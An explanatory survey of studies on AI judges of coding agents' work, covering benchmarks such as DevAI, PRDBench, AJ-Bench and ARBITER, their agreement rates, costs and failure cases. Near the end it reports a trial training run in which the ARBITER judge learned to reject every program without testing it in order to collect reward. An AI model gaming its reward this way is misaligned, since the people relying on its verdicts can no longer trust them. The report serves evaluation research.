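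The comparison favours the three human evaluators in one respect, because each helped form the consensus that served as the right answer, while the judge did not. But all three also co-wrote the paper, so an independent panel would have been more convincing.

For the version published at the ICML conference in 2025, Zhuge and colleagues recruited ten students of AI-related subjects who had no direct connection with the work. The students judged seven of OpenHands's projects, which had 42 requirements in total. Their majority vote matched the original consensus on 40 of these (95.2%). The researchers re-examined the two disagreements and decided that the original consensus was right. This is good evidence that the three evaluators' standard was not unusual, although the sample is small and covers only one coding agent.

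The main results are also reported to more decimal places than their precision justifies. If the 365 requirements were independent, an alignment rate of 90% would have a 95% interval of about ±3 points. But requirements within each of the 55 tasks are related, so the true interval is probably wider. The 30-point gap between the two judges on OpenHands is far outside the ±3-point range, but the differences between the agentic judge and the better human evaluators are within it.

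### Costs

The human evaluation took 86.5 hours, including the debate, which the researchers priced at $15 an hour, or $1,297.50. The agentic judge took 118 minutes and cost $30.58 in model calls, while the static judge took 11 minutes and cost $29.63. The agentic judge took about eleven times as long but cost only 3% more. Zhuge and colleagues attribute the small difference in cost to the static judge's lack of context selection, since the agentic judge made more calls but selected what to read.

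By these figures, the agentic judge saves nearly 98% of the cost and time of the human evaluation, which involved three people and a debate. The judge did not match their joint verdict, but it roughly matched a single evaluator. A single evaluator spent 19 hours on average before the debate, at a cost of about $290, so the saving against one person is closer to 90%. The saving in money would be larger at realistic wages, because $15 an hour is very little for an AI expert.

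### What the judges were agreeing about

None of DevAI's tasks involve changing existing code, so there is no diff to read, no old behaviour to preserve, and no caller elsewhere in the repository that a new line might break. The static judge's poor results are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge can assess a two-line repair in Django from the diff. The agentic judge's good results also do not show that it would find a broken caller in a repository with thousands of files.

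The agentic judge did not run any of the programs either. With trajectories, it could see error messages that the coding agent had received, but it could not repeat a run or try a different input. Its verdicts without trajectories used no evidence from running the code.

The human judgments mostly didn't depend on running the code either. In notes written after the first round, one evaluator wrote that there was no need to run the code, and another had "just" looked it over without running anything. Only the third required that the code run and do what the requirement asked. This evaluator agreed best with the final consensus for all three coding agents, though that may be a coincidence. Two of the evaluators accepted a saved model if the file was in place and not empty. High agreement with this panel therefore shows that the judge can check whether the requested parts of a project are present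 and look right, but not that it can tell whether they work.

The judge's errors also show the limits of looking at files. In one case described in the 2025 version, the coding agent had made up a dataset instead of using a well-known collection of news articles. The judge checked the file's path and contents and concluded that the dataset was the real one, but the human evaluators noticed the substitution. (The accompanying table reverses the two verdicts.) In another case, the project had to tune the settings for training a model. The judge accepted it because the settings had values, but the humans wanted code that adjusted them. Of the judge's 36 errors on OpenHands's work, 18 concerned datasets or data processing.

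Changing the model had less effect than changing the modules. The judge's alignment was 87.8% with Llama 3.2, 88.7% with Qwen 2.5 Coder, 90.2% with GPT-4o and 93.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude comes from a different company than GPT-4o, so its slightly higher score is some evidence against the possibility that the judge did well because it and the coding agents all ran on GPT-4o.

### PRDBench: judges that run the program

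Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation*, extended the approach to judges that execute code. Their benchmark, PRDBench, has 50 Python projects and 1,258 criteria. As in DevAI, coding agents build each project from scratch, but every criterion comes with a command to run and a description of the expected result. For 408 criteria, the command starts a unit test. Another 732 require the judge to operate the program from the command line, and the remaining 118 require it to compare a file the program produced with a reference file.

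In a project that chooses the site of a logistics centre, for example, the judge runs a test for one criterion to check whether the calculated coordinates fall within a given region. For another, it runs a script and checks whether the map shows the shops in blue and the proposed centre in red. The judge can read files, run commands and pass images to a model to interpret. It gives 2 points if the result is as expected, 1 if the program runs but the result is wrong, and 0 if the program fails to run. Two people also scored each criterion independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

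Fu and colleagues tested three large general models as judges, along with a much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, before and after training it for this task. They trained it on a larger model's evaluations, keeping only those whose scores matched the human scores, then removing any that were too long or misused the tools. This left 911 of 2,147 evaluations.

| Judge | Same score as the humans, familiar coding agents (513 criteria) | Same score as the humans, new coding agents (605 criteria) |
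|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 70.5% | 55.5% |
| Three large general models | 89.8% to 90.6% | 87.1% to 88.1% |
| Small model, trained | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Human annotators | 95.8% | 95.8% |

"Familiar" here means the training data included evaluations of other projects by the same coding agents. The trained judge averaged 108 seconds per criterion, and the humans more than 600.

The untrained model had the same tools as the others, so tools alone are not enough. It often failed to stop. In one case it repeated the same few steps 170 times before it finished checking a documentation file, though its score was right. The large models sometimes misused evidence too. GPT-5.2 ran many commands but seldom read files. When judging whether a program could import a table of data, it marked the program down because the output did not match the expected text exactly. The human annotators gave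 full marks, as did the trained judge, which had read the specification and the sample table before running the program.

Unlike DevAI, PRDBench measures agreement for verdicts based on running programs. But it has no static judge for comparison, so it cannot show how much the tools contributed. The paper also does not give the distribution of scores for these test sets, so readers cannot calculate kappa.

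The high agreement also depends on commands prepared in advance. In another experiment, the coding agents could design their own interfaces, and the judge had to adapt the tests to them. The differences between the agents' scores shrank, and Fu and colleagues could not tell the agents' errors from the judge's failures to adapt the tests. They consider the fixed commands more reliable for now. Judging an unfamiliar pull request is usually harder, because nobody has specified which command will show whether the change is correct.

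Fu and colleagues also report that Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, meets 73% of DevAI's requirements, far more than the agents of 2024 did. If that figure is right, a judge that marked every requirement as met would agree with the correct verdicts on Claude Code's work 73% of the time, and the alignment rates of 2024 are not directly comparable with those of newer judges.

### AJ-Bench: the same model with and without tools

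The cleanest comparison of judges with and without tools comes from outside software development. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 trajectories of agents working on 155 tasks. The agents had to find information on the web, reorganise files and databases, or edit office documents through a graphical interface. Each trajectory is labelled as a success or failure, except for web searches, where each item in the agent's answer is labelled instead. A static judge reads the trajectory, while an agentic judge can also search the web or inspect the files, database or screen as the agent left them.

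Shi and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On a 100-point scale, tools raised the average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek V3.2. The gains varied widely by type of task, from less than 2 points on databases to 31 points on presentation slides for GPT-5 mini.

F1 does not count correct rejections, so a judge that accepts everything can score well. The published error rates imply that half of the office-task trajectories succeeded, so accepting all of them would give an F1 of 67. GPT-5 mini scored below that on all three types of office document without tools (45, 48 and 64) and above it with tools (72 to 82).

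A stronger model can make up for a lack of tools, at least on these tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.0 without tools, which is higher than GPT-5 mini with tools and only 2.3 points below DeepSeek V3.2 with tools. Tools also don't help every model on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on web searches and slides when given tools, but fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on the file tasks. The harness matters too. In a different harness, which made the judge write out its reasoning before each action, GPT-5 mini with tools did worse on broad web searches (51.1) than without any tools (60.8).

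A higher F1 can also hide an increase in false acceptances, as it would have in DevAI. On multi-step web searches, tools raised DeepSeek V3.2's F1 from 62.9 to 82.1, mostly because the model rejected 17% of correct items instead of 49%, but its false acceptance rate rose from 21% to 36%.

Shi and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3.2 used tools as a judge, its errors seldom came from choosing the wrong tool. Much more often, it misread a tool's output or drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one task, an agent was supposed to move every file with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared all the files, found the remaining copies and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but still accepted the agent's interpretation as defensible.

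## How much does exploring the repository help when no code is run?

AJ-Bench compared the same models with and without tools, but none of its tasks involved a code change. In March 2026, Ugare and Chandra of Meta made a similar comparison for patches at the first three levels of access, without running the repository's code.

The judge compared a new patch with the reference patch. The two counted as equivalent if every relevant test gave the same result with either one, so in practice the judge had to predict whether the new patch would pass the tests. Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the new patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Ugare and Chandra sampled 100 patches that passed the tests and 100 that failed.

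Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the patches at each level. When exploring, they could also read the repository's tests. In a fourth condition, they explored the repository and had to fill in a written template of evidence before answering.

| Condition | Sonnet 4.5: accuracy (errors) | Opus 4.5: accuracy (errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Issue and patches, one call | 80.0% (40) | 86.0% (28) |
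| Plus the full modified files, one call | 82.0% (36) | 87.5% (25) |
| Exploration | 84.5% (31) | 87.0% (26) |
| Exploration with the evidence template | 91.5% (17) | 93.0% (14) |

Exploring the repository made little difference on its own. Sonnet made five fewer errors than when it was given the modified files, and Opus made one more. The template cut Sonnet's errors by another 14 and Opus's by 12, while the average number of steps rose from about 20 to about 40.

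With 200 patches, an accuracy of 87% has a 95% interval of about ±5 points. The differences between the first three conditions could therefore be noise, but a sample this small could also miss a real gain of a few points from exploration. The template's gains of 6 and 7 points are probably real. They are about as large as the margin of error for a difference between two separate samples, but the conditions shared the same patches, which usually makes a comparison more precise, and both models improved by a similar amount.

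All of these judges did far better than the diff-only judges in Li's study. When half the patches are good, Youden's J equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so Sonnet's J was 0.60 even in the first condition, while the medians for Li's judges were 0.19 to 0.38. The patches differed between the studies, but much of the gap probably comes from the reference patch, which Li's judges did not have. Ugare and Chandra also tried a method without a language model, which counted a patch as correct if its text overlapped with the reference patch by more than a set threshold. This was right 73% of the time, for a J of 0.46, though they chose the threshold that worked best on these same patches.

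Someone reviewing a new pull request has no reference patch, and often no tests written for the change. The 93% accuracy therefore applies to settings where a known solution exists, such as benchmarks and the training of coding agents.

### What the evidence template changes

The Django case with the misleading function name shows how the template can help. Two patches try to print the last two digits of years before 1000, so the year 476 should give 76. The first patch calls `format(476, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters. The second divides 476 by 100 and prints the remainder. Python's built-in `format` would turn 476 into "0476", which ends in "76". Without the template, the judge assumed the first patch called this built-in function and declared the two patches equivalent.

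But the file being changed, dateformat.py, defines its own `format` function on line 340. Python looks for a name in the file before it looks among its built-in functions, so the first patch calls the file's version. That version expects a date. When it receives the number 476, it tries to read the number's day, and the program stops with an error. The first patch therefore fails the test for years before 1000, and the second passes. With the template, the judge searched the file for the definition, read it and followed the call to the error.

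The decisive definition is in the same file as the change, so a judge given the full modified file would have had it in the prompt. The case is better evidence for tracing calls carefully than for exploring the repository. Another Django case depended on other files. One patch left out a change to the code that handles users' sessions, and only the judge with the template noticed that existing session tests would fail.

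Under the template, the judge first states what each patch changes and what the fail-to-pass tests check. For each of those tests, it then predicts the result with each patch and traces the code to explain why. It does the same for any pass-to-pass tests that the patches might affect differently, and considers unusual inputs only if an existing test uses them. It can call the patches different only if it names a test that tells them apart, and equivalent only if it explains why no such test exists.

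Ugare and Chandra compare the completed template to a certificate and write that the agent cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims. But it can do both, because the template is only part of the prompt and nothing checks what the model writes in it.

A harder test used 170 pairs of patches by different agents for the same issues, favouring pairs that looked alike but had different test results. The published rates imply that 100 pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. With the template, Opus wrongly called 7 of the equivalent pairs different, down from 22, and 12 of the different pairs equivalent, down from 15. Most of the gain therefore came from recognising good patches, as it did for the agentic judge in DevAI. For a team that mainly wants to keep bad patches out, the improvement from 15 errors to 12 is small and could be due to chance.

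Opus still misjudged 14 of the 200 patches in the main experiment, and its errors were mainly of three kinds:

- It assumed what a function did instead of following the call, despite the template's instructions.
- It guessed the behaviour of an outside library from its function names, because the library's source code was not available.
- It noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that no test would detect it.

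Installing the libraries would help with the second kind even if the judge only read their code. More reading may not help with the third kind, because the judge has already found the evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

### Does the template need exploration?

The main experiment did not test the template without exploration, so it cannot show whether the two work only in combination. Ugare and Chandra tested all four combinations on a related task, in which Opus saw a failing test for a Java program and had to find the faulty lines. The bugs were small enough for all the relevant source code to fit in one prompt. The template raised the share of bugs that Opus located completely within five guesses from 55.6% to 63.9% without exploration, and from 60.5% to 72.1% with it.

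The template therefore seems to help even when the judge has nothing left to search for. But the percentages imply that the mode without exploration covered 36 bugs and the mode with it covered 43, so the gains are three and five bugs respectively. The two modes also did not cover exactly the same bugs.

The template does not help every model on every task. In a larger test with 90 bugs, where the model always explored the repository, Opus improved from 43.3% to 47.8% but Sonnet fell from 31.1% to 30.0%. On 15 questions about how existing code works, the template raised Opus's score from 78.3% to 87.0% but Sonnet's only from 84.2% to 84.8%. A long written trace can also create false confidence in a wrong answer. On one question, Opus traced five functions and found a real edge case, but missed that later code already handled it.

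In October 2026, He, Wang and colleagues tested the template on four other models in *Agentic Interpretation*, alongside a stricter version of their own. In their version, the model submits each claim as a separate record, which the harness accepts or rejects. The harness checks that any file and line the model cites exist, but it cannot check whether the cited code supports the claim. It also rejects a verdict if a required part of the analysis is missing or if the verdict contradicts an outcome the model has already recorded.

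The models had to predict whether patches would pass their tests, again without running code. The stricter system beat both a plain exploring agent and Ugare and Chandra's template on every measure that He, Wang and colleagues reported for this task. On SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of newer issues, it raised GLM-5's accuracy by eight points over the plain agent and its F1 for rejecting bad patches from 0.256 to 0.543. For Qwen3-Next-80B, a smaller model, that F1 rose from 0.032 to 0.496.

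The plain agent's F1 of 0.032 suggests that it accepted nearly every bad patch, even though it could explore the repository. Li's diff-only judges had the same fault, and exploration alone evidently does not fix it. Enforcing the structure helped these models reject bad patches. The template hardly helped Opus do so on the paired patches, possibly because Opus already caught most of the bad ones.

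### Context that someone else chooses

If exploration helps only because the judge sees more code, a fixed program could collect that code in advance and save the extra steps. The studies that gave judges extra context had discouraging results, but they supplied only small amounts of it.

Extra context lowered all eight models' scores in Kumar's SWE-PRBench. Kumar added the context in two steps, first extracts from the surrounding code and then outlines of the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, which combines recall, precision and several other qualities, fell from 0.190 to 0.135 after the first step and to 0.122 after the second. Kumar describes a steady decline for every model, but both Mistral models recovered slightly at the second step.

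Kumar argues that the added code draws the models' attention away from the changed lines, as can happen in long prompts. But these prompts were all short, and their lengths differed by only about 500 tokens at most. The program that built them also included changes from at most four files, so even a model that received every extract might not have seen the whole diff.

The decline was steepest on issues that the paper classifies as dependent on the surrounding code, where Sonnet's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10. That result depends on an inconsistent classification, which puts either 40% or 21% of the pull requests in this group.

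*AACR-Bench* directly compared supplied context with exploration. Five models wrote review comments in four set-ups, always with the pull request's title and description. In the first, they had only the diff. In the next two, a program added three passages from the repository, chosen by shared words in one set-up and by similarity of meaning in the other. In the last, the models ran inside Claude Code, which let them explore the repository. The table gives F1 on a 100-point scale, measured against the benchmark's 1,505 verified comments.

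| Model | Diff only | Passages with shared words | Passages with similar meaning | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5 | 14.6 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 14.0 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 6.8 |

(The paper's own table appears to attach the shared-words results to the wrong models. Its separate recall figures make it possible to match them correctly, as above. The paper also reports that these passages cut Claude's F1 by 31%, but that figure comes from the mix-up.)

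The supplied passages changed F1 by less than one point for every model. Exploring the repository raised Claude's F1 slightly and lowered the other four models' F1 sharply. Claude's precision rose from 8.7% with the diff alone to 39.9% as an agent, but its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. All five models wrote fewer comments as agents, at most 0.15 per patch, compared with 0.86 to 2.35 with the diff alone.

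Exploration may not have caused that drop, since Claude Code also added its own instructions and way of working. The agents had no advantage even on the comments that should suit them best, those labelled as needing other files or the pull request's description. Claude found 13.8% of these 233 comments as an agent and 38.6% with only the diff and the description. Some of them may have needed the description but no other files.

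Carefully chosen context can help a little. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) scored review comments based on the revisions they led to. The best mix of context, neighbouring code and similar past changes, raised the score by 3.76 points when the model listed every issue it found and by 1.16 points when it named only the main one.

These three studies scored review comments, so they provide little evidence on whether extra context improves verdicts on correctness. The best evidence on that is still Ugare and Chandra's second condition, where providing the full modified files raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points, almost to the level of free exploration. A judge that can explore the repository can also find a broken caller in an unchanged file, if it looks there.

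### Exploring first and scoring afterwards

Some systems use an agent to explore the repository and write down what a correct patch should do, then a separate model to score patches against those notes. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the issue, explore the repository for up to 30 turns and write a checklist, usually of around 20 criteria. Claude did not see the reference patch.

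The criteria cover whether the patch edits the right places, meets the issue's requirements, avoids cheating (by weakening tests, for example) and should behave properly when run. Each has a weight w_i of 1, 2 or 3. GPT-5 then reads the patch and gives each criterion a mark s_i of 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. The patch's score is the weighted share of criteria that it meets:

S = Σ w_i·s_i / Σ w_i

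If a patch meets criteria with weights of 3, 3 and 2 but fails another with a weight of 2, it scores 8/10 = 0.8.

Exploring the repository makes the criteria more specific. For one issue, a checklist written from the description alone included whether the patch modifies the file that generates the HTML for a certain feature. After exploring, the agent named the class and the file.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the method on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with two coding models writing 16 patches for each issue. Each method picked the patch it scored highest, and the benchmark's tests checked whether that patch was correct.

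| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B's patches | Qwen3-Coder-30B's patches |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Static judge with the issue and the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Similarity to a patch by the exploring agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Tests by the exploring agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Checklist without exploration | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| Checklist after exploration | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

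The checklist written after exploration did best on patches from both coding models. On Qwen3-32B's patches, exploration added 4.0 points, and without it the checklist would not have beaten the static judge. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, exploration added 1.4 points, and most of the improvement came from having a checklist at all. The standard error of each percentage is about 2.2 points, so the smaller gain could easily be noise, and even the larger one is not conclusive. The static judge did better than the two methods in which the agent explored and then wrote a patch or tests, so exploration was not enough by itself.

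The checklists sometimes caught faults that the benchmark's tests missed. In one case, Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, crashed when it saved a figure with a smaller inset chart. A patch prevented the crash by giving the inset a size of zero. It passed the tests but failed checklist criteria about keeping the inset in the right position. However, the checklist also required the fix to set a particular variable in a particular method, even though a sound patch could have solved the problem another way.

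Raghavendra and colleagues asked GPT-5 to review such disagreements for 100 issues. When a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 considered 54% of the failed criteria useful and 46% redundant, too specific or otherwise misguided. This is not an independent check, because GPT-5 had also marked the patches against the checklists.

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) splits the work in a similar way but gives its judge the reference patch. The judge first uses the issue and the reference patch to write two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else might break. A separate agent investigates each question with read-only commands and returns an answer with supporting code. The judge then reads the answers and the candidate and reference patches, and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The score is the probability the judge assigns to 1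 rather than 0.

The judge is Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that the researchers trained on a larger model's investigations, keeping only those whose verdicts matched the test results. They used AUC to measure how well the judge's scores separated good patches from bad ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good patch scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. On a 100-point scale, an AUC of 50 is no better than chance.

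On 500 patches from SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless scored 81.0. GPT-5.4, which had the reference patch but did not explore the repository, scored 75.9, and the best of four other trained models that predict test results scored 66.7. On 276 patches from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, Dockerless scored 72.1, GPT-5.4 scored 59.5, and the best of the other trained models scored 62.9.

Zeng and colleagues credit the combination of exploration and training for these results, but training seems to matter more. When their judge asked no questions, and so explored nothing, it still scored 78.3 on the SWE-bench Verified patches. It scored 81.0 with four questions, 79.6 with six and 80.3 with eight. The largest gain from exploration, 2.7 points, is not much larger than the standard error, which is about 2 points for a sample of this size. That gain may also overstate the benefit of exploration, because the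 researchers had trained the judge to work from answers and then tested it without them to get the 78.3.

In one example, the evidence appeared to help the judge recognise a good patch that looked unlike the reference. The patch, which passed the tests, corrected the colour of a Matplotlib label with a single inline condition, while the reference introduced a new variable. Dockerless gave the patch a score of 0.996, and the best of the other trained judges gave it 0.035.

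The scores were also useful for training coding agents, the system's purpose. Zeng and colleagues took an agent that solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified and trained it further, using either Dockerless's scores or real test results as the reward. It reached 62.0% with the scores and 62.4% with the tests. Both gains are small for a benchmark of 500 issues, but the execution-free reward did not appear to be much worse.

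Both designs have a limitation that Ugare and Chandra's judge does not. The agents explore the repository before they see the patch under review, so they can only look for problems suggested by the issue or the reference patch. If the patch makes some other function return None instead of an empty list, the agents won't know to check that function's callers. The model that scores the patch sees the change but can't search the repository.

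## What does running the code add to the verdict?

If a patch makes a function return None instead of an empty list, a judge that can run the repository's code can run the callers and see whether they crash, instead of working out what each one will do. It first has to take several steps, which the two-line Django repair can illustrate.

The judge first needs a working copy of the software. According to Zeng and colleagues, this requires building a container image (a packaged system with the right version of every dependency), finding the relevant tests, and writing scripts that run them and read the results. Even advanced automated pipelines succeed on only a limited share of repositories, and many private or old projects have no reproducible environment.

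Then the judge reproduces the problem on the old code. In the Django case, a login without a username should cause at least one database query on that code. If it causes none, the judge hasn't triggered the problem, and seeing no queries after the fix wouldn't show that the fix works.

Next, the judge applies the patch, repeats the attempt and runs the project's existing tests. It also needs the test results from the old code to tell which failures the patch caused.

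The existing tests cover only what somebody thought of earlier, so the judge also reads the change, looks for a way it could be wrong, and writes a test for that. For example, a change to Django might lock people out of sites that use an email address instead of a username. A test with one such login would show whether it does.

The last step, interpreting the results, can go wrong even when every test passes. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes an issue with the wrapper that Django's commands use to print messages. Calling the wrapper's flush method should push any waiting text to the output, but it had no effect. One model's patch made every write flush the output and left the flush method unchanged. The official test writes a message, calls flush, writes another message, and then checks that at least one flush reached the output. The patch passes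 because the writes did the flushing. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called flush, nothing reached the output. The patch also crashes on outputs that can write but not flush, which used to work.

A failed run can mislead too. In another of Gao's cases, a patch to pytest, a Python testing tool, deleted a neighbouring function's return statement. Pytest calls that function when it starts, so it crashed before it reached any test. Gao records such a result as unknown instead of failed. The crash reveals a serious fault in the patch, but it does not show whether the patch fixes the issue. When Gao restored the return statement, the tests ran and showed that the patch did not fix the issue.

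Gao also tested how well two models interpret records of test runs. All 122 verdicts they returned were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported facts and another 11 overstated what the test had established.

### One failure is proof, but many passes are not

A program is correct if it behaves as required for every valid input. One failure on a valid input therefore proves a fault, but however many tests pass, other inputs remain untested. If a fault affects a share r of inputs, n random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − r)^n. About 90% of the time, 1,000 random tests will miss a fault that affects one input in 10,000.

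A mathematical proof can cover every input. *SWE-Proof* (2026) supplies formal specifications and machine-checked proofs for the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. But a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, so somebody still has to specify the right behaviour.

A failing input proves a fault only if the program is supposed to handle that input and the judge knows the correct result. Programming contests meet both conditions, so they are a good place to measure how much running code can help.

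### ARBITER and its contest programs

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a judge called ARBITER. It receives a contest problem and one program, and can write and run code in a sandbox, but it cannot see the official tests or a correct solution. It returns a verdict and a short diagnosis. If it predicts a failure and the program compiles, it also returns a small script that prints an input on which the program should fail.

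Software outside the judge then checks that this counterexample follows the problem's rules, and runs both the program and a correct solution on it. The counterexample succeeds if the program gives a wrong answer, crashes, or exceeds the time or memory limit. The judge does not receive the result during its run.

For the evaluation, Deng and colleagues built USACO-JUDGE, a set of 900 C++ programs written by five language models and five human programmers for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. The easy part has 270 programs for 18 problems, and the hard part has 630 for 21 problems. In both parts, a third of the programs pass the official tests and two thirds fail, some only narrowly. A judge that rejects every program would be right about 67% of the time.

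The researchers also used UOJ-Bench, an earlier set of 1,525 faulty contest programs. The 479 easy ones fail the standard tests, while the 1,046 hard ones each passed those tests until another user found an input that broke it.

The base model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. The table compares it without tools, with tools, and after the training that produced ARBITER. GPT-5.5 had no tools. The second column covers the faulty programs from both sets.

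| Judge | Faulty programs broken by a counterexample | Accuracy, USACO-JUDGE easy | Accuracy, USACO-JUDGE hard | Accuracy, UOJ-Bench easy | Accuracy, UOJ-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen without tools | 16.1% | 66.4% | 64.6% | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen with tools | 40.6% | 85.6% | 65.3% | 71.8% | 67.4% |
| ARBITER | 62.7% | 94.2% | 84.5% | 87.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.5 without tools | 81.5% | 94.4% | 90.8% | 91.9% | 89.9% |

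Tools alone made Qwen two and a half times as likely to find an input that breaks a faulty program, and training raised that success rate by a further 22 points. Tools had a much less consistent effect on accuracy, which rose by 19 points on the easy part of USACO-JUDGE, barely changed on the hard part, and fell by 15 to 20 points on UOJ-Bench.

The fall in accuracy on UOJ-Bench is mostly a result of how the set is composed. Every program in it is faulty, so accuracy is the share of programs that the judge rejects. Without tools, Qwen rejected 87% to 88% of them, but its counterexamples worked for only 17% of the easy programs and 11% of the hard ones. With tools, it rejected fewer programs, but its counterexamples worked for 41% of the easy ones and 31% of the hard ones. It probably accepted some of the others because its tests found nothing wrong, although a failed search does not prove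 that a program is correct. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also produced many more working counterexamples with tools, while its accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points.

Accuracy obscures a real improvement on the hard part of USACO-JUDGE. The next table gives the shares of good and faulty hard programs that each judge accepted. The rates for faulty programs are calculated from the published precision and recall.

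| Judge | Good programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen without tools | 25% | 13% | 0.11 |
| Qwen with tools | 61% | 21% | 0.40 |
| ARBITER | 67% | 7% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 without tools | 80% | 4% | 0.77 |

Without tools, Qwen rejected most programs, both good and faulty, so its accuracy was close to that of a judge that rejects everything. With tools, it accepted far more of the good programs and somewhat more of the faulty ones. These acceptance rates imply an accuracy of about 73%, but the reported figure is 65%. The most likely explanation is that some runs ended without a verdict and were counted as errors.

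GPT-5.5 still did better on the hard programs than ARBITER, even though it could not run anything. A contest program is short and self-contained, and the prompt includes the full problem, so a strong enough model can invent an input and trace the program on it without tools. GPT-5.5 offered a counterexample for 96% of the faulty hard programs, and 97% of its valid counterexamples worked. ARBITER's figures were 92% and 87%. Deng and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5 with tools, so their results do not show how much it would have gained. ARBITER is a small model, but it came close to GPT-5.5 at much lower cost. Its output cost about half a cent per program, compared with 29 cents for GPT-5.5. A stronger model without tools would probably have less of an advantage in a large repository, which doesn't fit into a prompt.

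### How much a failed search is worth

A search that finds no counterexample is still evidence that the program is correct, and its strength depends on how good the judge is at finding faults. Let π be the share of programs that are good and h the share of faulty ones that the judge can break. Among the programs it fails to break, the share that are good is

π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − h))

On the hard part of USACO-JUDGE, one third of the programs are good (π = 1/3). Qwen without tools broke 22% of the faulty programs, so only 39% of the programs it failed to break were good. With tools it broke 46%, which raises that share to 48%. ARBITER, a trained judge that searches thoroughly, broke 79%, which raises it to 71%, so more than a quarter of the surviving programs were still faulty.

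The official tests have the same weakness, and in two cases a counterexample outweighs their verdict. In the first, ARBITER tried 2,000 random inputs on a program that had received full marks and found no wrong answers. It then noticed a loop whose running time grows with the square of the size of the largest group of identical items. Putting all 200,000 items into one group forced the program through 40 billion steps and past the time limit. The second program, also fully accepted, used zero to mean "no constraint", although zero was also a legal value for a constraint, and a 14-byte input broke it.

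### Why rewarding verdicts alone made the judge stop testing

Deng and colleagues trained ARBITER by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earns the most reward. In a trial run, they rewarded only correct verdicts. The reward rose, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to below one.

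This is because 85% of the 20,000 programs in the training set were faulty, so the model could earn most of the reward by rejecting every program without testing it.

Most of the final reward for a correct rejection depends on evidence. The rejection itself earns only 0.05. The judge earns another 0.15 for a script that runs and prints a valid input, 0.75 if that input breaks the program, and 0.05 for naming the right kind of failure. A correct acceptance earns the full 1 because there is no counterexample to find.

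Under these rules, a judge that has found no counterexample should usually accept. If the program is correct with probability p, accepting it earns p on average and rejecting it earns about 0.2(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above about one sixth. ARBITER did not become that lenient. It accepted only 7% of the faulty hard programs and rejected a third of the correct ones.

The researchers also tried a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong acceptance. Partway through training, the version with the penalty accepted about 7% of the faulty hard programs and 63% of the good ones, compared with 11% and 77% without it. They left the penalty out of the final version, but a team that merges code without further review might prefer to keep it.

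### Pull requests rarely come with exact specifications

A contest problem defines every valid input and which answers are correct, but an issue in a software project is often just a few paragraphs about something that went wrong. A judge that writes a test for the issue has to decide what should happen instead, so a failing test may show only that the patch does something the judge did not expect.

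*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this matters. Coding agents wrote tests for 619 issues from real projects in ten programming languages. The researchers ran these tests on 82,579 patches by other agents, about a third of which pass the projects' official tests. The researchers used the same tests for every patch for a given issue, so no test targeted a particular patch's weak points.

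The tests that GPT-5.6-sol wrote rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 85.9% of the wrong patches and accepted 66.8% of the correct ones. GPT-5.6-sol's tests reproduced the issue, rejected every wrong patch and accepted every correct one for only 9.2% of the issues. This is a strict standard because each issue had 133 patches on average. The benchmark also excludes issues that the test writers consistently reproduced in a preliminary trial, so the tests would probably do better on ordinary issues.

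One of the issues concerned Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch, as it should. But the test also required an error message if the setting was empty, which isn't in the issue, so it rejected a correct patch. It also accepted a patch that the official tests reject, because it didn't check the order of the addresses. The issue has no requirement about order either, so the official test may be at fault there.

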